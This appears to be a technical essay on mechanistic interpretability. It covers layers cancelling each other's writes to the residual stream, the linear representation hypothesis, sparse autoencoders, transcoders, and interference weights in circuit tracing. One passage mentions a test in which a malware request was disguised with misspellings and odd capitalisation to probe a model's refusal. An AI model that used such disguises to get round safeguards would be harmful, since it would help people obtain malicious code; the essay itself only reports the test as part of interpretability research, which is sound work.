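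A layer can write against the stream without writing against the previous layer. Suppose the stream is (4, 1) and the previous layer wrote (0, 1). If the next layer writes (−1, 0), its cosine with the stream is −0.97, but its cosine with the previous write is 0. Damping can't directly explain a negative cosine with the stream, because normalisation removes the stream's length from the layer's input, so making the stream longer doesn't make the layer oppose it more.

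The results for Llama 3.1 70B therefore show that large models can have many layers that write against what is already in the residual stream. They don't show how much adjacent layers cancel, or whether closed gates are responsible. None of these studies covers a frontier model, and many of the largest recent models are mixtures of experts, the type with the least evidence. Measuring a frontier model wouldn't take much text, since Dam and Gopalakrishnan used 16 documents of 192 tokens each for their main results, but it would require access to the model's internal activations.

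## What cancellation does and does not show about linear representations

Cancellation can look like evidence against the linear representation hypothesis, because a model that writes a vector and then removes it isn't just collecting features in a sum. On the other hand, vectors can cancel only if they add. How much cancellation matters depends on which of four claims someone means by the hypothesis:

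1. Direction: each feature has a direction of its own.
2. Addition: the scaled directions add up to the activation.
3. Persistence: a feature stays in the residual stream until a later layer reads it.
4. Independent reading: a component can read one feature without knowing which others are active.

Researchers usually state the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that features are directions that combine by addition. A lot of practical work relies on two further assumptions, that a feature's direction persists through later layers and that it can be read independently of other features. For example, someone who adds a vector to the residual stream at layer 10 to change a model's tone needs that vector to persist until the layers that set the tone.

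### What interference threatens

Constructive interference makes it harder to say what a feature's direction is. In the autoencoders that Prieto and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, "Christmas" got much of its value from "December" and related words. Each word still had one fixed direction, which the researchers could read directly from the weights.

In a language model, researchers would have to estimate the direction, and words that occur together distort the estimate. Suppose a model represents "Christmas" and "December" with perpendicular unit vectors $w_C$ and $w_D$, and adds each vector to the activation when its word is present. "December" appears in 60% of passages that mention Christmas and 10% of passages that don't. Subtracting the average activation without "Christmas" from the average with it then gives $w_C + 0.5\,w_D$, which has a cosine of 0.45 with $w_D$ even though $w_C$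 is perpendicular to it.

No kind of interference is evidence against addition, since cancellation depends on addition. If three equally active features point at 120 degrees to each other, they sum to zero, so they can't be recovered, but the sum is still correct. Cancellation isn't evidence for the linear representation hypothesis either. The architecture adds the components' writes whatever they contain, so cancelling writes would occur even in a model that didn't represent features as directions.

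Erasure and damping challenge the idea that what a layer writes to the residual stream persists. In GELU-4L, six heads removed most of what a head two layers earlier had written. Partial removal also adds up. If each of four layers removed a fifth of what remained of a vector, 41% would be left. A defender of the hypothesis can answer that it describes an activation at one place, not what later layers do to it. Uniform damping is also fairly harmless. If a layer shrinks every feature by a fifth, their proportions stay the same, and layer normalisation corrects the overall size before the next read. Removing one feature and leaving the others is more serious because it changes those proportions.

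Constructive and destructive interference can both distort the reading of a single feature, because a plain dot product picks up every overlapping feature. Shi and colleagues review how wide a layer must be for its features to be recovered despite this. For one linear readout to recover every combination of active features, the width must grow nearly with the square of the number active at once. For a method that searches for a small set of features to explain the activation, the width needs to grow only roughly in proportion to that number, but the method has to estimate the features together.

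A transformer can avoid some of this problem because it only has to handle combinations of features that occur in real text, and its neurons apply nonlinear functions that can filter out small errors. Reading a feature well enough to use it is also easier than recovering its exact value.

### Additive writes in a nonlinear network

Some researchers defend methods such as steering, which means adding a vector to the stream to change a model's behaviour, by pointing out that the stream is linear. Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that this claims too much. The final vector is a plain sum of the writes, but each write is a nonlinear function of the stream before it. If someone adds $v$ at an early layer, the later stream changes from $h$ to

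$$h' = h + v + \text{(changes in all the later writes)}$$

The last term has no simple form, and the damping measurements show that it can be large. In Llama-3.2-1B, adding one unit along a random direction makes the next MLP write about 0.46 units less along that direction, so only about 0.54 units remain after that MLP. The addition may also change what the MLP writes in other directions.

Hewitt adds that any network is "linear" in the sense people have in mind. Even without residual connections, each layer's activation is a weighted sum of the outputs so far, with a weight of 1 for the latest output and 0 for the rest. This is mathematically correct, but the weights matter in practice. In a transformer, an early write reaches a late layer directly, along with any later writes that have cancelled part of it, whereas without residual connections it reaches that layer only through the layers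 in between.

Hewitt isn't arguing against the linear representation hypothesis, and accepts that additive changes often work surprisingly well. Residual connections may help training find functions that use additive information. But the architecture doesn't guarantee this, so it needs to be tested for each method. Hewitt grants exact linearity only for the last step, from the final vector to the logits.

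Tests so far have had mixed results. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strongest version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which all features are linear, universal, scalable and disentangled, is "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. But it finds ample evidence that directions approximate some features well, and that scaling them often has a steady effect over a useful range.

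### Describing cancellation with different features

The best defense of the linear representation hypothesis is that cancellation may come from a poor choice of features. In the bracket checker, an attention head writes $v$ for each opening bracket and $-v$ for each closing one. If we treat "opening bracket" and "closing bracket" as separate features, they interfere almost completely. The interference disappears if we instead use a single feature, "openings minus closings", which has one direction and a value that can be positive, negative or zero.

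A better choice of features is more than a change of names, and it has made real networks look simpler before, as when Nguyen reordered the numbers in modular multiplication. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) recounts another case, OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board linearly once they described each square from the player's point of view, as "empty", "mine" or "theirs". A separate direction for each of these states on each of the 64 squares would take 192 directions. The paper splits these directions into an embedding for each square, an embedding for each colour, and a matrix that binds the two. Two directions for the same square can then overlap simply because they share that square's embedding.

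The reply doesn't work for the antipodal pairs in "Toy Models of Superposition". These networks store two features in one dimension as $h = f_1 - f_2$ and recover them with ReLUs:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | $h$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Although "feature 1 minus feature 2" describes $h$ perfectly, the network has to output the two features separately, and a linear readout can't recover them from their difference. Shi and colleagues report that the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, while a readout with a ReLU approaches 100% as the features become rarer. Renaming the features doesn't remove this nonlinear step. It also doesn't help when both features are active, because the activation is then the same as when neither is.

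A new description can also fail to fit every layer. In the earlier quotation example, the direction represents "opened and not yet closed" only after both components have written to it. If the second component is in a later layer, a component that reads the direction between those two writes gets only "opened". The direction's meaning therefore changes between layers, so persistence fails however the feature is described.

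A more general worry is that the reply can be made to work too easily. Any activation can be written as a sum of directions if someone can choose the features after seeing it, since its own coordinates will do. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. The claim is much stronger if representations count as the same only when they differ by a rotation than if they can differ by any reversible function.

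The reply is therefore convincing only if something besides a good fit determines the features. In the word autoencoders, the task determines them because the network must output particular words. In the bracket checker, "openings minus closings" is a good feature because the network needs the difference to do its task. Without such a reason, a linear description shows very little about how the network computes.

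### Features that form circles

Some features need two or more dimensions, which is a separate matter from interference. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) looks for such features. It calls a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as one for each breed of dog. A circle can't be split either way, because its horizontal and vertical positions are usually both nonzero and each limits what the other can be.

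To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped the directions in sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by cosine similarity. Training for sparsity favors covering a circle with many similar directions, because using one direction at a time is sparser than always using two. In GPT-2, the clusters for days, months and years each formed a circle with its items in the right order. These clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combined score for irreducibility. So overlapping directions in a sparse autoencoder can be parts of one feature instead of several features that interfere.

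The researchers then asked models questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is":

| Model | Weekdays (49 questions) | Months (144 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but answers no better than chance, which would give about 7 and 12 correct answers. Having a circle therefore does not show that a model can calculate with it.

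The evidence was better for the two larger models. Engels and colleagues moved the starting day to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of that activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the preferred answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the results suggested that the angle represents the day.

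Circular features, such as the months of the year, are evidence against the idea that every feature is one-dimensional, but they can still add as vectors. The circle lies in a two-dimensional space, where vectors add and cancel as usual. If a residual stream contained January and July equally, they would sum to the centre of the circle, which doesn't represent any month. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, argues that most existing work could adapt to multidimensional features with little change, but that researchers would have to start over if features didn't add and scale.

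Engels and colleagues found few such features that they could interpret, and weren't sure whether others were hard to find or rare.

Later work also makes it less clear what the circles are for. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B works out what month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than moving halfway round the circle of months.

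The evidence comes from copying part of the layer 18 activation from one question to another. When Feucht and colleagues copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied in the other direction, it tended to answer 14. Among the questions about months that the model got wrong, the copied activation still produced the correct sum 63% of the time, so in those cases the model had added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month.

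Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, do the addition, and the same ones do it for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. They represent the sum on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than 12. The model therefore still uses features that need two dimensions, but not the 12-month circle that the shape of the month representations suggests. Steering the answer with these circles required making them ten times their usual size, so other parts of the activation probably matter too.

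The experiment also shows that a finished computation can be mistaken for erasure. Just before the layer-18 MLP, swapping the part of the activation that represents the starting month changed the answer almost every time. Just after it, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, and Feucht and colleagues describe the input as "consumed". But the vector for August may still be in the residual stream. Once the model has computed 14, replacing that vector no longer changes the sum, even if the vector is still there. To show erasure, the researchers would have to measure how much of the vector remains, as Janiak and colleagues did with the projection ratio.

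### Codes that use magnitude

Networks that store several things along the same directions at different sizes are a more serious departure from linear representations. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. GRUs are an older kind of network that processes a sequence one token at a time, updating a single vector.

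In the smallest GRUs, the gates that control how much new information enters close gradually, so each symbol has a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because a reader has to peel off the outer layers to get to the inner ones. The digits of 5.27 work in a similar way. They share one number, with no separate direction for the 2, so reading the 2 requires subtracting the 5 first.

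To test this, they tried to change stored symbols and checked whether the network then repeated the altered sequence exactly. Two methods assumed that each symbol, or each pair of neighbouring symbols, had its own set of dimensions. The onion method changed a symbol by adding the difference between two learned vectors, scaled for its position. In the decimal example, changing the 2 to an 8 means adding 0.1 × 6, which gives 5.87. The table shows how often each method worked:

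| Size of the running vector | Own dimensions for each symbol | Own dimensions for each pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The smallest networks still repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly, so they had stored the symbols somehow. The linear methods worked on a similarly small network trained without feeding its outputs back in, so small size alone probably doesn't explain why they failed on the others. The larger GRUs stored each symbol in its own dimensions when they had enough of them. The onion method worked on these GRUs too, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses an onion code. The evidence that the smallest networks use one is that the onion method worked on them and the linear methods failed.

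An onion code violates two of the four claims. A symbol in a given position has no direction of its own, and nobody can read it without knowing the symbols stored at larger magnitudes. The claim about addition still holds, since adding a vector can change a symbol. Reading the code requires cancellation, because each layer has to be subtracted to reveal the next.

It is much less clear that transformers do anything like this. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists circular features and the onion code as counterexamples, but only the circular features come from transformers; the onion code comes from GRUs. Layer normalisation would also hinder a code based on the length of the whole stream, although it would preserve the relative sizes of different parts.

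Magnitude may still matter in transformers in other ways. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) suggests that direction mostly determines where attention goes, while magnitude affects how strongly later layers process a token and carries information about how deeply the token is nested in the sentence's grammar. The paper presents this as a working hypothesis for models with standard layer normalisation. It may not apply to models that use RMSNorm, a simpler version common in current language models.

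### How tidy are the neurons?

While circles and onions suggest that networks are less simple than the hypothesis says, recent studies of neurons suggest the opposite. A neuron has two poles, its positive activations and its negative ones. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. The new percentages depend on how many weak activations researchers count and on what they regard as one job, so Cammarata treats them as a rough guide.

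Some of Cammarata's best evidence comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary architectural improvements, without changing its size or training data, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. If a lack of room made networks mix unrelated things, the smallest versions should have mixed them the most. Instead, their neurons responded to broader categories, such as many kinds of car.

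Cammarata thinks that many neurons only seem mixed because they start by detecting one thing and extend to related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron could easily take these for an arbitrary combination.

Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons write instead of what activates them. They interpreted each neuron's output vector with the J-lens, a method that reads out the concepts activations represent from their average effect on later activations. They tested these interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Even a neuron whose inputs look unrelated can have the same effect each time. One Llama 3.1 neuron promotes "John"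 both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the question of who wrote the fourth Gospel.

The 1% figure depends on the quality of the readouts, and Anthropic had reported a month earlier that noise from some token positions can corrupt the averages behind the J-lens. The transplants tested the vectors by their effects and showed that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This makes it less likely that cancelling writes mean different things in different layers. It also supports the claim that directions have stable meanings, but it doesn't show that the vectors themselves persist.

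MLP neurons are also as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide, according to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and found that removing the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations raised its loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

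In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need per token to stay within the same 2.9% limit. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied also has a shared expert, which they left intact. With its neurons included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 8%.

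Neither side's results show that there is little interference in the residual stream. Whether each neuron responds to a single feature doesn't determine whether the feature directions are perpendicular. Shi and colleagues point out that a rotation can make every neuron respond to a mixture of features while the features' directions stay perpendicular. Conversely, neurons that each have one clear function can write vectors that overlap.

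In the largest Gemma 3 model, the 286,000 neurons that matter on a single token all write to a residual stream with a few thousand dimensions. At most a few thousand of their output vectors can be perpendicular to each other, so the vectors have to overlap. Many of the rest may point in similar directions because they have similar meanings, and so reinforce each other. Others must partly cancel or add small errors. Examining the neurons one by one doesn't show how much reinforcement, cancellation or error there is.

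The sparsity results may also help show whether damping is useful. In the gated models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan studied, much of the damping came from thousands of neurons with closed gates, each contributing very little. Removing the weakest activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B probably removed many such contributions, yet the model got only slightly worse. But the few mixture-of-experts models tested so far show no cancellation between adjacent layers on average, so this model may have had little damping to begin with. Measuring damping before and after removing the weakest activations, both in this model and in a dense one, would show whether a model can perform well without it.

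## What cancellation means for feature dictionaries and circuit tracing

Suppose one layer of a language model adds a vector $v$ of length one to the residual stream, and the next layer adds $-0.8v$. Later layers then receive $0.2v$. What a researcher can learn about this cancellation depends on the kind of feature dictionary they train and where in the model they train it.

Three sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained at different places in the stream would encounter different amounts of $v$:

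| Where the SAE reads the stream | Amount of $v$ | Squared error from leaving $v$ out |
|---|---|---|
| Before both writes | 0 | 0 |
| Between the writes | 1 | 1 |
| After both writes | 0.2 | 0.04 |

A feature for $v$ would do little to improve the SAE trained after both writes, so that SAE may never learn one. Comparing it with the SAE trained between the writes might show that a feature had shrunk or disappeared, but not what caused the change.

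Training an SAE on the second layer's write instead of the whole stream helps only partly. SAE features normally can't have negative values, so this SAE needs a feature with direction $-v$ and value 0.8. That feature is active on the same texts as the feature for $v$, and a person might give both the same label. Only the angle between their directions shows that one undoes the other.

A transcoder for the second layer's MLP can represent the cancellation as a feature that reads along $v$ and writes $-0.8v$. If the MLP cancels $v$ only in computer code, the feature can also read whether the text is code. But the transcoder would not capture the cancellation if the second layer's attention heads produced it.

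A cross-layer transcoder can describe the same cancellation with one feature or two. A single feature in the first layer can add $v$ to that layer's MLP output and $-0.8v$ to the next layer's, or each layer can have its own feature. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) trained cross-layer transcoders with a sparsity penalty that probably favours the single feature. For small activations, the penalty is roughly proportional to the length of a feature's output vectors when they are concatenated across layers. If $v$ has length 1, that length is $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.8^2} = 1.28$ for the single feature, while the lengths for the two separate features add up to $1 + 0.8 = 1.8$.

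The single feature makes the cancellation hard to see. Its connection to a feature in a later layer uses the sum of everything it writes in between, so its connection to a third-layer feature that reads along $v$ is 0.2. A reader can't tell from 0.2 alone that it is the sum of 1 and −0.8. The single feature would also make wrong predictions if the second MLP responds to $v$ regardless of what wrote it. If an attention head wrote $v$, the MLP would cancel it, but the feature would be inactive, so the transcoder would predict no cancellation.

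Ameisen and colleagues found a constructive version of this problem with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the traced circuit contained a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, and groups of Copenhagen and Denmark features that repeatedly reinforced each other. With a cross-layer transcoder, features in the first layer replaced the path, and the mutual reinforcement disappeared. This second circuit is easier to read, but it is less accurate if the model really works through these steps.

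### Vague labels, strong steering and better transcoders

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* suggests that cancellation between adjacent layers could help explain three observations about feature dictionaries. All three explanations rely on the propose-and-reject hypothesis, which holds that the residual stream contains both lasting features and candidates that the next layer will remove.

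The first observation is that many SAE features don't seem to fit the text that activates them. In 2024 work by Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, a language model rated more than half of an SAE's active features as irrelevant or only vaguely related to the text. If some of these features were candidates that the next layer would remove, their labels wouldn't fit the text. But Patrawala and colleagues didn't check whether the features with poor labels were the ones that the next layer removed.

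There are other reasons to distrust labels. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. People also make mistakes when they label features from example texts. Ameisen and colleagues found a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, and at first thought it represented any sum ending in 5. They caught the mistake because in arithmetic they could test the feature on every pair of two-digit numbers.

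Cancellation can explain the vague labels only if it is selective, because a layer that shrinks every feature by the same proportion affects suitable and unsuitable features alike.

Second, steering can require setting a feature to as much as ten times its highest natural value. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this is because the added vector has to overwhelm the next layer's correction. In their experiments, the correction began to weaken once the previous layer's write was two to three times its normal size.

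Proportional shrinkage can't explain the tenfold amplification either. If a feature naturally reaches a value of 5 and the next layer removes 30% of it, 3.5 remains. A steering vector of size 5 along the same direction would also shrink to 3.5, so it should have the same effect as the natural feature. For cancellation to explain the amplification, the next layer would have to remove a larger share of the added vector than of the natural feature. Propose-and-reject predicts this because the added feature doesn't fit the text, but the comparisons between writes in the section on adjacent layers showed little sign of such selectivity.

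A steering vector of natural size might have too little effect for other reasons. The text still supports the model's original answer, and a natural feature usually appears with related features that strengthen its effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's experiments showed that small changes to early activations can also have almost no effect on later layers.

Shrinkage still matters for steering because it varies widely between directions. In every gated model that Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured, the next MLP removed at least 77% of the added vector for at least one in twenty random directions. For at least another one in twenty, it enlarged the vector by a third or more. Two steering vectors of the same size can therefore reach later layers at very different sizes. Patrawala and colleagues propose using the Jacobian to find directions that the next layer doesn't oppose. The variation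 makes this worth trying, but neither paper tested it.

The third observation is that transcoders seem to work better than SAEs. Patrawala and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Gonçalo Paulo, Stepan Shabalin and Nora Belrose that transcoders reconstruct activations more faithfully and have more interpretable features. Transcoders can represent a correction as a response to the input, as in the example with $v$, which might explain the advantage. But they also learn a different task from SAEs, so the advantage could have other causes. Comparing the two methods in models with and without cancellation would help test this. If cancellation is the reason, the advantage should be smaller in GPT-2, where adjacent layers reinforce each other.

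General shrinkage could even make an MLP harder for a transcoder to approximate. Dam and Gopalakrishnan point out that a transcoder for a gated MLP has to fit the shrinkage along with everything else. The shrinkage comes from thousands of neurons, but a transcoder uses relatively few features at a time, so some of the shrinkage may end up in its reconstruction error. Adding a simple linear map alongside the features might account for the uniform part.

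### Virtual weights and interference weights

Circuit tracing also requires knowing how features affect each other. A transformer has no single weight that connects a feature in layer 3 to one in layer 10, but researchers can calculate one. The virtual weight from a source feature to a target feature is the dot product of the vector that the source writes and the direction that the target reads. For a cross-layer transcoder, it is

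$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell} d_{s,\ell}\Big) \cdot e_t$$

where $d_{s,\ell}$ is what source $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, $e_t$ is the direction that target $t$ reads, and the sum runs from the source's layer to the layer before the target's. The virtual weight doesn't depend on the text, so in principle the full set describes how the features interact on any input. It covers only direct effects through the stream, without paths through attention heads or other features.

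Because features overlap in the stream, nearly every pair has a virtual weight, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues examined a feature that makes an 18-layer model name a game. Many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features with no obvious relation to games, which the researchers attributed to interference weights.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies the problem in the small autoencoders from "Toy Models of Superposition". If $W$ is the matrix that compresses the features, $W^\top W$ contains a weight from every input feature to every output feature. With 100 features, that makes 10,000 weights, although the features pass through only 20 dimensions. The task is to copy the input, so ideally each feature would connect only to itself. The other connections exist because the features have to share dimensions.

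When Olah and colleagues trained two networks from different random starting points, the useful weights were positive in both, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. They also built a harder task with 128 features in 16 dimensions. Useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size there, so discarding small weights would remove useful connections and keep some interference. They describe their results as preliminary and ask readers to treat them with low confidence.

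An interference weight can be defined in two ways. Under the first definition, interference is the difference between the network's weights and the ideal weights it would have with enough dimensions. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it doesn't raise the loss. The definitions disagree about overlap that helps the network. For example, the connection from "December" to "Christmas" in Prieto and colleagues' word autoencoders is interference under the first definition, because an ideal copying network wouldn't need it. It isn't interference under the second, because it makes the reconstruction more accurate.

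Olah and colleagues also trained a network on two groups of features that never appeared together. Weights between the groups varied more than weights within them, and some were very large and negative. These negative weights do no harm, because they only lower readings that should be zero anyway, and the ReLU sets the negative results to zero. Someone who looked only at the weights might think that features in one group suppress those in the other, but this doesn't happen on real data because the two groups are never active together.

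One way to find such weights is to check whether the two features are ever active together. Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by a factor that depends on the activations $a_s$ and $a_t$ of the source and target:

$$V_{st} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}$$

If the features are never active together, the result is zero. When the researchers ranked the game feature's connections this way, many more of them made sense.

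But this method also hides successful suppression. If a negative weight always keeps the target inactive when the source is active, the two features are never active together, so the score is zero, the same as for a negative weight that does nothing. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the method handles inhibition poorly.

### A one-layer model with 331 million virtual weights

Turner and colleagues looked for interference weights in a small trained language model by measuring what individual weights do. Their transformer had one layer, four attention heads, a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters. It had no normalisation, so the effect of each path was a fixed product of matrices. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder with 4,096 features and added back the transcoder's error so that the model's outputs did not change.

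The vocabulary had 4,096 tokens and a text could have 1,024 positions, which gave 5,120 possible inputs. Writing out every virtual weight produced about 331 million numbers:

| Connection | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Token or position to logit | 21.0 million |
| Token or position to feature | 21.0 million |
| Feature to logit | 16.8 million |
| Token or position to logit, through four heads | 83.9 million |
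| Token or position to feature, through four heads | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions, for the attention scores of four heads | 104.9 million |

Training couldn't set all of these virtual weights separately, because they all come from 2.9 million parameters. An update that improves one therefore changes many others.

Turner and colleagues gave each weight two scores. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether or not the change is an improvement. For a weight $w$ that affects the logit of token $j$, the formula is

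$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

Here $s$ is how active the source is and $p_j$ is the probability the model gives the token. If $w$ and $s$ are both 1, the weight's effectiveness is 0.125 when the token's probability is 50%, but only about 0.0005 when it is 0.1%. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if its token is never a plausible answer.

A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in loss when the researchers remove it. Suppose a weight adds 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 50%. Removing the weight lowers the probability to 27%, which raises the loss by 0.62 if that token was the right answer and lowers it by 0.38 if it wasn't. In cases like this, the weight helps on average only if the token is right more than 38% of the time.

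The researchers' main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model predicts "E" after "IN". None of the three paths to the output gave "E" the highest score. The top-scoring token was " Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for attention and "ATION" for the MLP. But all three paths gave "E" a fairly high score, so it had the highest total. This is constructive interference at the logits, as in the earlier example of two attention heads whose outputs overlapped only on "3 and 4".

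The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to a logit was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight could only make predictions worse. It was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths kept the probability of "utions" low. This is clear evidence of an interference weight in a trained language model, and it doesn't depend on the quality of the transcoder, since the weight connects one token directly to another.

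When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second. The top weights all led to plausible endings in capital letters. Ranking by size worked well enough for other features. For example, the largest weights from a feature for Chinese text led to the beginnings of Chinese characters, and these weights were helpful.

Across the whole model, the most effective weights were nearly always helpful. In each of the six groups, the most effective helpful weight was at least about ten times as effective as any harmful one. Weights with moderate effectiveness were a mixture of both. To find out how many weights the model needed, the researchers removed them in order, starting with the least effective:

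| Share of weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

An increase of 0.01 nats in loss lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 1%. But keeping only 1% of the weights, roughly as many as the original model had parameters, made performance much worse.

Turner and colleagues also estimated helpfulness for a random sample of 7,765 weights. On average, 47.6% of them helped, though many only slightly. The total benefit from the helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm from the harmful ones. Keeping 90% of the benefit would take about 2.4% of all the weights, or around 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. So removing interference weights would not leave a model simple enough to read directly. The researchers suspect that a better choice of features might produce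 one that is.

These estimates come from removing one weight at a time, which can be misleading when weights cancel. Suppose two weights of 3 and −3 affect the same target and their sources are always active together. Removing either weight changes the target by 3 and may do a lot of damage, so both look helpful, even though removing both changes nothing. The share of helpful weights could overstate how many the model needs, and Turner and colleagues caution that the effect of removing several weights may not equal the sum of their individual effects.

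### Two kinds of cancellation in one feature

One of the transcoder features shows how cancelling weights can mislead. It activates strongly on newline characters, mostly in lists of declarations in computer code. But its largest positive direct weights from the model's inputs come from positions in the text, as if the feature mainly depended on how far into the text a token is. The weight from the newline token is positive but unremarkable.

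The position information also reaches the feature through attention, with the opposite sign. Turner and colleagues compared the two position inputs across 271 stretches of text. A line fitted to them had a slope of −0.993, so when one rose by 1, the other fell by about 1 on average. Their sum was roughly constant and never provided more than about 30% of the input needed to activate the feature. Although the position weights are large, together they do little more than add a small constant, so they would fail the input test.

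The feature actually relies on a different cancellation. Attention raises its input when the earlier text contains tokens typical of code, such as "public". This happens at spaces and other whitespace as well as at newlines, but the other whitespace tokens have strong negative weights to the feature. An example with invented numbers shows how this works if the feature needs a total of 4 to become active:

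| Current token | Earlier text | Input through attention | Direct input from the token | Total | Active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newline | Code | 5 | 0.2 | 5.2 | Yes |
| Space | Code | 5 | −3 | 2 | No |
| Newline | Ordinary prose | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | No |

The negative weight from the space cancels part of the evidence for code, so the feature distinguishes newlines in code from other whitespace in code. The negative whitespace weights and the newline weight ranked near the top by effectiveness. Ranking by size and looking only at positive weights would have led to the wrong explanation.

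### What reconstruction error leaves out

Turner and colleagues did not score the transcoder's error, so their figures leave out any part of the MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. In larger models, the missing part can be substantial. Ameisen and colleagues' largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, had 30 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with about 11.5% for the 18-layer model.

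Ameisen and colleagues study a prompt by drawing an attribution graph, which shows how active features affect each other and the output. They hold the attention patterns and normalisation fixed and add an "error node" for the part of each MLP's output that the features don't capture, so the graph reproduces the model's output exactly. An error node has no inputs, so the graph can show that the error affected the answer but not what caused the error. In one test, the researchers disguised a request for malware with misspellings and odd capitalisation. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

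Cancellation makes small reconstruction errors more serious. In the example with $v$ and $-0.8v$, suppose the transcoder gets the size of each write wrong by up to 10%. The amount left could be anything from $0.9 - 0.88 = 0.02$ to $1.1 - 0.72 = 0.38$, instead of 0.2. Both writes look reasonably accurate, but their sum could be almost zero or nearly twice what it should be. Adding the reconstruction error back corrects the total on that prompt without explaining it.

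The error also stays fixed when a researcher changes another part of the graph, which can make the graph's predictions wrong. Suppose the graph includes the feature that writes $v$, but the second layer's $-0.8v$ is part of an error node. The graph then predicts that removing the feature will lower a later reading by 1. In the real model, the second layer writes $-0.8v$ in response to $v$, so removing the feature removes both, and the reading falls by only 0.2.

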